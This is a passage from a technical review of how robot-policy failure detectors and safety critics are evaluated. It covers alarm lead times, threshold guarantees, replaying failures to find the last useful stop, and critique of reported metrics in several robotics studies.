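The comparison uses the same range of false alarm rates for both detectors, so looser thresholds cannot explain the differences. The paper's headline gain of up to 30 percent comes from the last row and is a relative improvement, not 30 percentage points.

Scores are much lower on new tasks than on familiar ones. Part of the familiar-task scores may come from recognising which tasks usually fail, so the new-task scores are better evidence about warnings.

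Podolinsky and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the exact failure time by moving every mark two seconds later, which can only turn late alarms into early ones. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's score rose by little more than 2 points, so few of its alarms came in the first two seconds after the original mark. But on LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the score of Sentinel's plan-disagreement monitor rose from 36 to 53. Many of its alarms must have come just after the mistake, so a late mark would have made reactions look like predictions.

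Moving the marks earlier would have been more useful for judging lead time. With the marks one second earlier, the score would have measured how many alarms came at least a second before the failure. Instead, an alarm counts as early even if it comes in the same policy step as the failure. A step lasts 0.4 seconds on LIBERO-X, and the study doesn't report the distribution of lead times, so a high score could come from alarms that leave the robot no time to respond.

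### A joint guarantee for false alarms and early detections

Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test to set two targets at once: a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures with an alarm at or before the mark. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the two targets, and list 181 possible thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the false alarms and the early detections in held-out rollouts.
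3. Accept a threshold only if the counts would be very unlikely when either true rate missed its target.
4. Use the accepted threshold with the most early detections, or report that no threshold qualifies.

If the new rollouts resemble the held-out ones, there is at least a 90 percent chance that every accepted threshold meets both targets. The test is strict because it covers many thresholds. With 80 successful held-out rollouts and a false alarm target of 15 percent, a threshold passes only if it gives false alarms on at most three of the 80, or about 4 percent.

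The researchers tried this in 14 LIBERO-X tests that held out different tasks or shuffled the data differently. No target for early detection could be certified together with a false alarm rate of 10 percent in at least half of the tests. With looser limits, the method accepted a threshold in about half of the tests or more:

| Targets: false alarms / early detections | Tests with an accepted threshold | New tasks: false alarm target met | New tasks: early detection target met | Actual rates on new tasks |
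|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 10% / 27% |
| at most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 16% / 37% |
| at most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 25% / 51% |
| at most 50% / at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 59% / 78% |

On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the method accepted a threshold. On new tasks, the guarantee does not apply, and the percentages come from only 7 to 10 tests, some of which share the same new tasks. The first pair of targets is very weak, since a monitor that flagged a random 15 percent of rollouts at their first step would meet it. The actual rates are more encouraging, as the detector flagged 27 percent of failures in time and raised false alarms in 10 percent of successes.

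The ordinary conformal threshold met its false alarm target much less often on new tasks, in at most 21 percent of tests for targets of 15 percent and above. Part of this gap arises because Learn-then-Test rejects the tests in which the detector performs badly and chooses cautious thresholds, whereas the conformal method always returns a threshold close to the target. Being able to decline to return a threshold is useful to an operator, but the comparison does not show that the score itself contains more early information.

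### Alarms that mostly follow the failure

The timing results differ for the sparse-feature monitor. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a long list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero. The researchers name a feature after a concept, such as "gripper closing next", if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active (nonzero). The monitor tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. For instance, the failure score can rise if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for a grasped bowl never becomes active.

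In simulation, the monitor separated failed from successful rollouts very well. On π0.5, it had an AUROC of 0.991, caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successes. But the median alarm came 10 steps after failure onset. On three sets of OpenVLA tasks, the median delays were 17, 28 and 25 steps, or about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds at 20 steps a second. In a version that combines several scores, only 7 to 21 percent of the OpenVLA alarms came before onset.

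These delays may even understate how late the alarms are. When a gripper misses an object, the phase deadline usually comes after the miss, because the deadline is the time by which most successful rollouts would have grasped the object. An alarm soon after the deadline therefore comes much later than the mistake. But if a slow robot misses the object after the deadline, the marked onset comes before any visible mistake.

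*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares the monitor based on named features with one that uses all the policy's internal activity. On two of the OpenVLA task sets, 29 to 38 percent of the second monitor's alarms came before the onset of failure. The paper treats this as a fault, arguing that the early alarms reflect differences between rollouts rather than the failure. That could be right, since some starting positions are harder than others. However, both monitors had a false alarm rate of 2 percent on one of the two task sets, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the earlier alarms there. The full activity may contain some early information that the named features miss.

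The monitor rarely detects failures in advance, but it detects them sooner than a simple time limit would, so elapsed time alone does not explain its results. An alarm that sounds once a rollout has lasted longer than 95 percent of the successful ones came a median of 49 to 158 steps after the onset of failure, much later than the monitor's alarm.

### Results on physical robots

Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 rollouts of eight tabletop tasks on a Kinova arm, of which 254 failed. More than half of the failures were bad grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds into the rollout. For each test, they left one task out of training. VLA-TuG scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on the left-out task. *SAFE* scored 25 on the left-out task, and random flagging would score about 20. The gap between the two detectors is negligible, since the standard deviation across tests was 12 points.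 When the researchers moved the failure marks one second later, *SAFE* scored slightly higher than VLA-TuG.

Each of these tests had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for setting the threshold. That was too few for Learn-then-Test to certify both targets, so the paper reports no hardware result for the joint guarantee. It also shows a rollout on a real robot in which an alarm comes before the gripper misses a toy mushroom, but one example doesn't establish how often alarms come early.

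The sparse-feature study used a Franka arm with a five-fingered hand for two tasks, placing a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and stacking cups. The robot failed in 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at the cup task. The main version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task, and both uncertainty ranges include 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The best of the versions fixed before the analysis reached 0.84 on the stove task, with a range from 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes.

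For the stove task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. The operator typically stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it had gone wrong, so the typical alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. That was probably too late to prevent the mistake, but still sooner than a person watching the arm would have stopped it.

On the cup task, the best version caught all six failures on the second cup and none of the four on the first. The first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned, so training on more attempts that stop this early may not help much. When the researchers retrained OpenVLA's monitor on as few simulated rollouts as they had for the real robot, its median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the difference between the real and simulated results to how little of each real failure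 was recorded. Only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed real attempt come after the onset of failure, compared with 64 to 66 percent in simulation.

### Why the studies disagree about early alarms

VLA-TuG and the sparse-feature monitor both read a policy's internal activity. From failed rollouts, VLA-TuG trains only on the steps before the failure, while the sparse-feature monitor trains only on the steps after the onset. This probably helps explain why VLA-TuG often gives an alarm before the mark and the sparse-feature monitor usually gives one after it. The policies, tasks and onset rules also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the experiment with four labelling schemes shows that changing the labels alone can greatly change the share of early alarms.

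A late alarm is weak evidence that the policy's activity contained no earlier sign of trouble. Early alarms are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect the task or the starting position rather than a grasp that is beginning to slip.

Failures seem harder to predict from the start of a rollout when the mistake happens much later. The sparse-feature study also tested its monitor on a simulated two-armed robot, using only the opening frames of each rollout. In a task where every failure involved an arm stopping short of a bell, the AUROC was 0.72. In a task where the arms lifted a pot, 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped it, and the AUROC was 0.58, with a range that included 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

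In simulation, detectors can flag some failures at or before the marked moment of failure, including on tasks they were not trained on, and do so more often than random alarms would. Tests on physical robots don't yet show this reliably for new tasks. None of the detectors learns by passing failure labels backwards in time, as a safety critic does, so the results show what information was available to a critic, not whether it would use it. An operator would also need to know whether the early alarms came while stopping the robot could still help, which none of the four studies measured.

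## Replaying failures to find the last useful moment to stop

Shangguan and colleagues replayed runs in which their robot dropped a loose object from its tray, stopping the arm at different times to find the last moment when stopping could still prevent the drop. An annotated failure onset does not show this deadline. Their reference event is also more reliable than an annotator's judgment because they tested the intervention.

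### How the search works

The robot is a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, and it moves the tray at the highest speed its joints allow. An attempt fails if the object falls off during the movement. If the object only turns or slides on the tray, the attempt counts as a success. The search for the last useful stop goes as follows:

1. Record a failed attempt and the moment of the fall. In simulation, a program detects when the object's centre of mass drops below the tray's. On the real robot, a person marks when the object starts to fall.
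2. Replay the movement and trigger an emergency stop halfway between the start and the fall.
3. If the object stays on the tray, search the later half of the interval. If it still falls, search the earlier half.
4. Keep halving until a stop at one timestep saves the object and a stop at the next timestep does not.

With a camera recording 30 frames a second, a fall at 0.86 seconds comes at about frame 26, so about five replays are enough to find the boundary. On the real robot, someone has to put the object back and run the arm again for every stop. This manual work limited the real dataset to 254 trajectories, compared with 5,775 in simulation.

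The arm actually brakes in each trial, so the measured boundary already accounts for braking time. The other delays included in the required lead time, such as processing the camera image, must still fit before that boundary.

### When halving gives the wrong answer

Halving the interval assumes that every stop before a certain moment works and every stop after it fails. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) uses a similar search to label states from which a robot cannot recover, and states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for labeling such states. If some controller could still rescue the robot at 0.6 seconds, a rescue was also possible at 0.5, because the robot could carry on for 0.1 seconds and then use that controller.

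This argument doesn't work for an emergency stop, which is one fixed action. For example, the tray might swing fast from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and slowly from 0.5 to 0.6, then speed up again, with the object falling at 0.8. A sudden stop during either fast stretch throws the object off, but a stop during the slow stretch saves it. The first replay stops the arm at 0.4 seconds and the object falls, so the researcher discards all later times and ends up placing the last useful stop at 0.3. It is actually at 0.6, so an alarm at 0.55 would count as late even though it came in time.

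In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found irregular boundaries like this in simulated pick-and-place tasks. They saved the full simulator and policy state every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted repeatedly from each one. In some restarts the policy continued, while in others the arm first ran a scripted recovery in which it paused, released any object it was holding and backed away. They retested 20 failures with 32 restarts per saved moment and intervention. In 8 of the 20, the success rate after the scripted recovery rose and fell over time in a way that a single boundary could not explain. A laboratory that can't test every moment could first try stops at evenly spaced times, then halve only the last interval in which the outcome changes from success to failure.

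The search also assumes that replaying the same stop gives the same result. On a real robot, the object may sit a few millimetres from where it was before, and two of the five boxes in the tray experiment had contents that could shift. Near the boundary, the same stop may save the object in one replay and lose it in the next. Halving never returns to a discarded interval, so one unlucky replay early in the search can move the result a long way. Repeating each stop helps, but it takes many trials. Even if a stop saves the object in ten out of ten replays, a laboratory can be 95 percent confident only that it works at least 74 percent of the time.

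Some replays should have no stop, because if the object sometimes stays on the tray anyway, some of the apparent rescues are luck. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, 14 of 66 failures had a saved moment from which the policy, with small random errors added to its movements, would probably have succeeded at least half the time without help.

Exact replay is much easier in simulation than on a real robot, but it still needs checking. In one study, all 3,000 test replays reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. A stricter test then showed that the policy's observations after a restart did not always match those from the original run, and the researchers had to repeat the affected experiments.

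### Results on the tray task

Shangguan and colleagues trained a network on camera images, the object's motion relative to the tray, the arm's joint positions and speeds, and the network's own recent scores. The version built on ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network, had these average results on the real robot:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.944 |
| Recall | 0.985 |
| Timeliness ratio (alarm time divided by last useful stop) | 0.932 |

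The averages come from ten splits of the recordings into training and test sets. The individual results are consistent with 27 test runs per split, and with eight false alarms and two missed failures across about 270 tests.

The study counts an alarm after the last useful stop as a false positive, not as a missed failure, so late alarms lower precision but leave recall unchanged. A monitor that warned in time for 50 of 100 failures, too late for the other 50, and never in successful runs would have 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision. The reported recall of 0.985 may therefore overstate the share of failures flagged by the last useful stop, but that share is still about 93 percent even if all eight false positives were late alarms. This is a strong result for a physical robot, although it covers only one task and five kinds of box.

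Shangguan and colleagues tested ten variants of the comparison method, FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues train only on successful runs. All ten flagged essentially every run, in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, the variants had a recall of 1.000 and precision between 0.478 and 0.507, close to the share of runs that failed. Their timeliness ratios were only 0.195 to 0.303, so a ranking by average lead time would have put them ahead of the much more accurate network.

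Alarms in every successful run suggest that these runs did not resemble the calibration runs, as with Xu and colleagues' crumpled towels, or that something was wrong with the setup. An uninformative score alone can't explain them, because a conformal threshold limits false alarms even for such a score. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open, which would help little when the gripper holds the tray throughout. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a properly calibrated novelty score would work on fast lifting.

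In simulation, Shangguan and colleagues removed one input at a time from a larger version of their network. Without joint speeds, precision fell from 0.995 to 0.384 while recall stayed at 0.995, so the network was flagging nearly every run. Removing the images lowered precision only to 0.973. The warning therefore depends heavily on how the arm is moving, and the arm moves fast in successful runs as well as before falls. But precision also fell to 0.314 without the network's own past scores, so the network may work badly whenever certain inputs are missing. This makes the size of the drop a poor measure of how much information the joint speeds carry.

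### Why the timeliness ratio rewards waiting

The timeliness ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when the alarm sounds at the last useful moment to stop. Shangguan and colleagues chose it because stopping a factory robot too early wastes time, and the ratio does penalise a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run. But it also penalises a useful safety margin. If the last useful moment is 0.8 seconds into the run, an alarm 0.4 seconds earlier has a ratio of 0.5, while an alarm 0.01 seconds earlier has a ratio of almost 0.99.

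With the same assumed deadline of 0.8 seconds, the real-robot result of 0.932 means the alarm comes at about 0.746 seconds. That leaves 54 milliseconds, less than two camera frames, to process the image, compute the score and send the stop command. Since 0.932 is an average, some alarms probably left even less time. In a slower task with a deadline at 8 seconds, the same ratio would leave more than half a second. Reporting the margin in seconds for each failure would be more useful to an operator than an average ratio.

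The margin is small because the risk labels reach 0.5 at the last useful moment to stop, and the alarm threshold is also 0.5. A network that learned its labels perfectly would therefore raise the alarm exactly at that moment, leaving no margin. An operator could get an earlier alarm by training on labels that reach 0.5 sooner or by lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms.

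The network is a supervised risk predictor rather than a safety critic, because its labels mark the last useful moment to stop in every failed training run, whereas a critic would learn only from the fall itself. When the researchers replaced the smooth risk curve in the labels with a sudden step, precision in simulation dropped from 0.995 to 0.314. The experiment shows that cameras and joint sensors can reveal a coming fall before the last useful moment to stop, but not that a critic would learn to recognise it.

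Shangguan and colleagues also used the score to slow the real arm as the risk rose, starting well before the score reached 0.5. In their example, a movement that should have taken 1.2 seconds ended in a fall at about 0.86 seconds without speed control. With speed control, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. We can't tell from one example how often this works, but it illustrates why slowing down early and gradually may be better than waiting for the last possible moment to stop.

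### Each intervention has its own deadline

The last useful stop depends on the braking as well as on the state of the object. A robot with stronger brakes might be able to stop later, or its harder braking might throw the object off. The restarts by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show how much the choice of intervention can matter. The table gives the number of failures with at least one recoverable moment, meaning a saved moment from which the estimated chance of completing the task was at least 50 percent:

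| Policy and simulated test | Failures | Recoverable if the policy continues | Recoverable with the scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate errors added to its actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, larger errors added to its actions | 87 | 51 | 41 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. In its first test, 13 failures had a recoverable moment with either intervention. In these, the scripted recovery moved the last recoverable moment later by a median of 40 steps, although in two the moment came earlier. In the last two tests, the recovery did more harm than good overall.

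The last recoverable moment also depends on how much time the robot gets after a restart. The main analysis gave each restart only the time left in the original attempt. When the researchers instead gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance, the last recoverable moment moved later by a median of 30 steps. More than half of the 55 failures also changed category, from recoverable to unrecoverable or the reverse. Anyone claiming that an alarm was early enough therefore has to specify the intervention, the time allowed and what counts as a rescue. In the tray experiment, a rescue only required the object to stay on the tray, while here the robot had to finish the task.

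A high share of late alarms may reflect how early the last recoverable moment comes rather than a bad monitor. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, that moment was often so early that an alarm at a random time came after it in about 73 percent of recoverable failures. A monitor's share of late alarms should therefore be compared with the share for random alarms on the same runs.

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that stopping and resetting the robot takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. Under that assumption, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose time overall if it raised false alarms in more than about 2 to 3 percent of successful runs. One real monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped moving for too long, had a false alarm rate of 7.25 percent, and using it took more time than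 never intervening. This was still true when they assumed that a reset took only as long as two attempts. Failures in these tests only wasted time, so the trade-off could be very different for a robot that might break something.

### Extending the method to grasping and insertion

Grasping needs interventions other than an emergency stop. If an object is slipping inside a closed gripper, stopping the arm may not stop the slip, but tightening the grip or lowering the object onto the table might. Replays would have to test each intervention separately. For insertion, the harm might be a force that damages a jammed part. The last useful moment to stop would then be the latest point at which backing off keeps the force below a limit. Contact forces can rise within milliseconds, so this moment may come very soon after the parts touch. Each late stop could also break a part, so it is sensible to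 start in simulation or with cheap replacement parts.

*SimPT* (2026) describes a system for collecting training data that could also be used for this search. The system saves a snapshot at each stage of a simulated task. After a failure, it restores the most advanced snapshot and lets a scripted expert try to finish the task. If the expert fails, the system goes back to an earlier stage. The first success identifies the latest snapshot from which the expert recovered, without assuming that a single boundary separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. The number of snapshots limits the precision, but a finer search could follow between the last two stages tried.

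The test should also account for the delay before an intervention takes effect. Liu and colleagues count a detection as timely only if the corrected actions start while their repairs can still work. In their simulated system, computing new actions takes a median of 286 milliseconds, or about three control steps. In *RoboRecover* (2026), three annotators watch each recording and vote on the recovery point. This requires fewer resources than replaying failures, but it doesn't establish the latest moment at which a particular intervention would work.

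On hardware, nobody can restore a saved state exactly. A policy that reacts to camera images may also choose different actions in the replay, so the robot would have to repeat its recorded actions up to the intervention. Even with the same actions, a grasp that failed by a millimetre might succeed in the replay, so repeated trials and replays without an intervention are more important here than in the tray task.

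Restarts in simulation could also test a safety critic. If the policy continues from one saved state 100 times and fails 30 times, an accurate critic that uses a discount of 1 for that policy should give the state a score of about 0.3. Repeating this at successive moments would show whether the critic's score rises when the real risk does. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used their restarts to evaluate failure detectors and simple measures of the robot's motion, but not a safety critic.

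## Robots run with the safety critic in control

Most experiments with actual safety critics put the critic in control. When the score gets bad enough, a program replaces the robot's next action with a safer one, and the researchers count the failures that remain. These counts matter to anyone who runs a robot, but they depend on the replacement actions as well as the score. Few of the experiments report how long before a failure the score changed.

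### From rejected actions to recovery policies

Srinivasan and colleagues used their 2020 critic to reject risky actions. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over.

Nakamura and colleagues later compared the 2020 critic with their own, which stores the worst margin ahead. In their simulated task, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Both critics used the same world model and the same classifier for fallen blocks. Before each action, the world model predicted the next state, and if the critic's value for that state crossed a limit, a safety policy acted instead. Each version ran 50 times:

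| Controller | A red block fell | Lifted safely | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 18 | 32 | 0 |
| With the 2020 critic, limit 0.1 | 14 | 34 | 2 |
| With the 2020 critic, limit 0.05 | 11 | 4 | 35 |
| With the margin critic | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The stricter version of the 2020 critic had almost as few falls as the margin critic, but mostly because it kept the arm from lifting anything. A failure count therefore needs a count of completed tasks beside it. With 50 runs each, the difference between 18 and 10 falls could also be partly luck.

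Both critics in this test estimate the outcome if the safety policy takes over, rather than if the task policy continues. A filter that uses such a critic is designed to warn late, because it should intervene only when a rescue is about to become impossible.

Nakamura and colleagues also show when the margin critic's value changed in one simulated run. The run used a sequence of 28 actions known to knock the red blocks over. The critic's value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier for fallen blocks, which uses only the present state, did not respond until step 28, when the blocks were down. The critic therefore gave a lead of 14 steps, but this comes from a single illustrative sequence and includes the time when an observer could see the blocks toppling.

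### Lifting an open bag of sweets

On the real Franka arm, the same kind of filter checked actions 15 times a second while the robot lifted an open bag of Skittles. The filter's world model was trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills.

Nakamura and colleagues trained two policies to lift the bag. The strong one learned from careful demonstrations of grasping the bag by the middle. The weak one learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, lifting by that end tends to spill the sweets.

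| Policy | Spills without the filter | Spills with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

If the filter had no effect, a difference as large as the weak policy's would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The four remaining spills were also smaller. Three were of a single sweet and the fourth was 24 percent of the bag, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85 percent.

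The comparison includes only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so it would not show whether the filter caused missed grasps. It also can't show whether the filter prevented spills by predicting them or just by making the arm move more cautiously. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull from the bag's closed end and slowed side-to-side swings. A fixed speed limit might have prevented many of the same spills, but none of the four conditions tested one.

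The most direct evidence about timing comes from a run in which the filter failed. To test unfamiliar bags, Nakamura and colleagues replayed the arm movements from a recorded spill with the filter switched on. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a table covered with black cloth, but not from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the filter began to override the movement before any sweets fell, so the warning came before a physical failure on a real robot. This order could be observed because the filter didn't prevent the spill. This is only one run, and the text gives no lead time in seconds.

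### A critic that looks a few steps ahead

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to protect a robot while it learns. The robot starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and improves it by trial and error. During these trials, it sometimes pushes an object out of reach or into something fragile, and a person has to step in.

Their critic imagines the next few actions. A world model predicts the result of each one, and part of the network estimates whether that step is a failure. The score is the discounted sum of these estimates:

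score = c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … + γᴴ·c_H

Here c₁ is the predicted failure one step ahead, γ is the discount and H is the number of steps ahead the critic predicts. If the score exceeds a limit, a recovery policy trained on demonstrations of escaping from danger chooses the action instead. Unlike the 2020 critic, this one doesn't learn by passing failures backwards in time. It can't predict failures more than H steps away. On the real robot, which acts about five times a second, a horizon of five steps would limit the warning to about one second.

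Li and colleagues compared this design with two variants in simulation. One variant used Recovery RL's simpler critic. The other kept the look-ahead critic but replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searches for safe actions in the world model. The table gives the average number of failed episodes during a million steps of learning:

| Task | Full system | Recovery RL's critic | Planner for recovery |
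|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without leaving the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball without leaving the workspace | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full system and the version with Recovery RL's critic differ only in the critic, so comparing them is one of the fairer tests of whether better prediction prevents more failures. The version with Recovery RL's simpler critic had 14 to 92 percent more failures, although in the vase task the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Better foresight could plausibly explain the gap, but so could more frequent intervention, and Li and colleagues do not report how often each critic intervened.

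In the planner results for the ball task, changing only the recovery method raised the number of failures from 879 to 2,023, a bigger effect than changing the critic. Both systems used the same predictions, so the higher total doesn't mean that the second system predicted failures worse.

Li and colleagues trained a real Franka arm to push a supposedly fragile object past a wall, to push an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and to kick a ball over uneven turf. Each method got 50 training episodes per task. They report that their method had 73.1 percent fewer failures on average than the same learning method without a critic or recovery policy. They did not run Recovery RL's critic on the arm.

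The hardware count is the number of timesteps spent in a failed state (failure state-action pairs), not the number of failed episodes. A ball that stays out of bounds for two seconds can add ten to the total if recording continues. The reduction in human interventions could therefore be larger or smaller than 73 percent. Li and colleagues give no warning times either. In the flower task, the person moved the obstacle at random, so a critic could have predicted only the impending collision, not the movement.

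### Retrying an insertion

*Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that tightens a nut with a wrench. The robot has to fit the wrench over the nut many times in a row. If each insertion succeeds 90 percent of the time, all ten in a run of ten succeed only 35 percent of the time.

The system predicts whether the current attempt will succeed. When the predicted chance of success is too low, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, and the system recognises every failed insertion and retries it once, each insertion will succeed 99 percent of the time and ten in a row will succeed 90 percent of the time.

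This improvement doesn't require a warning before the failure. According to Liu and colleagues, attempts fail because friction holds the wrench on the nut, the nut turns too far for the policy to realign, or the wrench starts in an unfamiliar position. Lifting the wrench fixes all three problems. Detecting them late wastes time but causes no damage, so lifting works just as well after the wrench has stuck if enough time is left for another attempt.

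Two of the forecasters are neural networks that use the recent positions of the wrench and nut as well as the elapsed time. The simplest forecaster uses only the elapsed time. It calculates what share of the training attempts still unfinished at the current step went on to succeed. If this share is below 20 percent, the robot retries. In simulation, most successes came between steps 50 and 100, so an attempt that is still unfinished long after step 100 has probably gone wrong.

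This forecaster triggers a retry at the same step in every unfinished attempt, regardless of what the wrench is doing. Its effect on reliability shows how much a robot can gain just from giving up at a sensible time. Only a larger gain from a network could be evidence that it predicts failures.

### How TAIL-Safe scores and corrects actions

Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe is unusual in reporting a lead time for a critic. The lead time is 8.2 timesteps, or 410 milliseconds, with a false positive rate of 1.58 percent and a false negative rate of 0.84 percent. How the critic gets its labels affects what these numbers mean.

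The system monitors a Franka arm that picks a red candy from a cluttered table or moves an object into a bowl. Ahmed and Begum first built a digital twin, a realistic 3D copy of the workspace made from 100 photographs. In the twin, they moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the robot's actions. This produced about 500 rollouts per task, and roughly 40 percent of them failed.

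A program computes three scores at each moment:

- Visibility is high when the target is near the centre of the wrist camera's image.
- Recognisability is high when the policy's internal encoding of the image resembles its encodings of the demonstrations.
- Graspability is high when the proposed action would bring the gripper close to a good grasp.

None of these scores uses force or slip measurements, so an object sliding out of a closed gripper could change them only through what the camera sees.

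A small network called WeightNet combines the scores into a margin:

h = w₁ · visibility + w₂ · recognisability + w₃ · graspability − τ

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the situation, and τ is a learned threshold. The weights need to vary because the gripper often hides the object during a normal grasp. For example, if visibility is then 0.1, recognisability 0.6 and graspability 0.9, with a threshold of 0.5, equal weights give a margin of only 0.03, while weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.26. In Ahmed and Begum's test, equal weights classified all 152 successful rollouts as unsafe, while WeightNet classified them all correctly.

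WeightNet learns from whole-rollout outcomes, so its margin reflects which situations tend to end in failure. The appendix describes 12 weighted components, some temporal, but the main text has only the three scores. If any component reflects elapsed time, the margin could get worse just because an attempt is taking a long time.

The critic learns to predict the smallest margin from the present step onwards, a label that never falls during a recorded rollout. If its value for the proposed action is negative, the program adjusts the action in small steps:

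new action = action + 0.05 · (direction in which the critic's value rises fastest)

It repeats this up to ten times and stops as soon as the value is no longer negative. The method works only if the value has a clear slope, so Ahmed and Begum added a training term that makes the value peak at actions from successful rollouts and decline with distance from them. The correction therefore moves the robot's action towards those that worked before in a similar situation.

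### Where the 410 milliseconds come from

The robot acts 20 times a second, so the lead time of 8.2 steps is 410 milliseconds. It comes from an ablation, a test of what each component contributes, using 270 rollouts of the candy task, of which 152 succeeded and 118 failed. Ahmed and Begum's project page says these rollouts were run in the digital twin, so the lead time was not measured on a physical robot.

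Ahmed and Begum never state which event the 410 milliseconds precede. It could be a missed grasp, the first negative margin or the end of the rollout. The failures they illustrate include grasping the wrong candy and never reaching the goal, and in the second case the event may be the time limit.

The appendix gives a different detection latency, "23 ms before failure" for 270 trajectories, and the project page also gives about 23 milliseconds. This differs from the earlier figure by a factor of 18, though the two may not measure the same thing.

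The difference determines whether the warning is useful. A lead of 23 milliseconds is less than half a control step and shorter than the 43-millisecond camera latency that Ahmed and Begum report. A lead of 410 milliseconds would be more practical. The three scores update ten times a second, so they can be up to 100 milliseconds old. Subtracting this and the camera latency would still leave about 270 milliseconds, which is enough for an automatic correction but probably not for a person to react.

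It is also unclear whether the 410-millisecond lead time is for the critic or the margin, because the figure appears in a paragraph about WeightNet. The project page describes the 270 test rollouts as held-out, but WeightNet's training set also had 270 rollouts, with the same split of 152 and 118. If they are the same recordings, the lead time was measured on WeightNet's training data.

The two error rates are calculated over individual moments, not rollouts. The false positive rate of 1.58 percent matches a table in which the critic wrongly flagged 128 of 8,133 safe moments. These could all come from a couple of rollouts or be spread over more than a hundred, so the rate does not show how many successful rollouts would have a false alarm. In the same table, the critic missed none of the 18,844 unsafe moments, which doesn't fit the stated false negative rate of 0.84 percent.

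Some of the unsafe moments also appear to come from successful rollouts. The appendix gives task lengths of 80 to 120 steps. If no rollout lasted longer than 120 steps, the 118 failed rollouts contain at most 14,160 moments, so at least 4,684 unsafe moments must come from successful rollouts. These would be spread over at least 40 of the 152 successful rollouts. An alarm with its threshold at zero would sound in all of these, giving a false alarm rate of at least 26 percent if the event is task failure. Ahmed and Begum count these alarms as correct because the labels mark the moments as unsafe. But their appendix reports no false positives for whole trajectories, so they presumably use a different rule there.

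### What the critic adds to its own heuristic

On a larger set of 480 candy-task rollouts, the critic had an AUROC of 0.999 for individual moments. The margin h also scored 0.999, without any prediction of the future. This is expected, since the critic's labels come from h, and the critic's AUROC mainly shows that the network reproduced those labels. If h did not reflect a slipping object, the label and the critic could both miss it, and the AUROC would still be almost perfect.

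The better test of whether the critic predicts failure uses what Ahmed and Begum call deceptive states, in which the present margin looks fine but the attempt later fails. In this test, the critic separated safe from unsafe states with an effect size of 0.93, compared with 0.29 for the margin alone. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by their typical spread. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.58.

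This is the strongest evidence in the study that the critic predicts something about the future that the margin does not. The separation is still far weaker than the headline AUROC, and the result doesn't show how long before the failure these states occurred. The project page describes the same two effect sizes as comparing whole trajectories between WeightNet and an instantaneous heuristic, so it is unclear what they measure.

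The critic's calibration error of 0.37 is also hard to interpret. The critic's value is not a probability, and Ahmed and Begum do not explain how they converted it into one. They also do not say whether 0.37 is a fraction or a percentage, and an error of 0.37% would be tiny.

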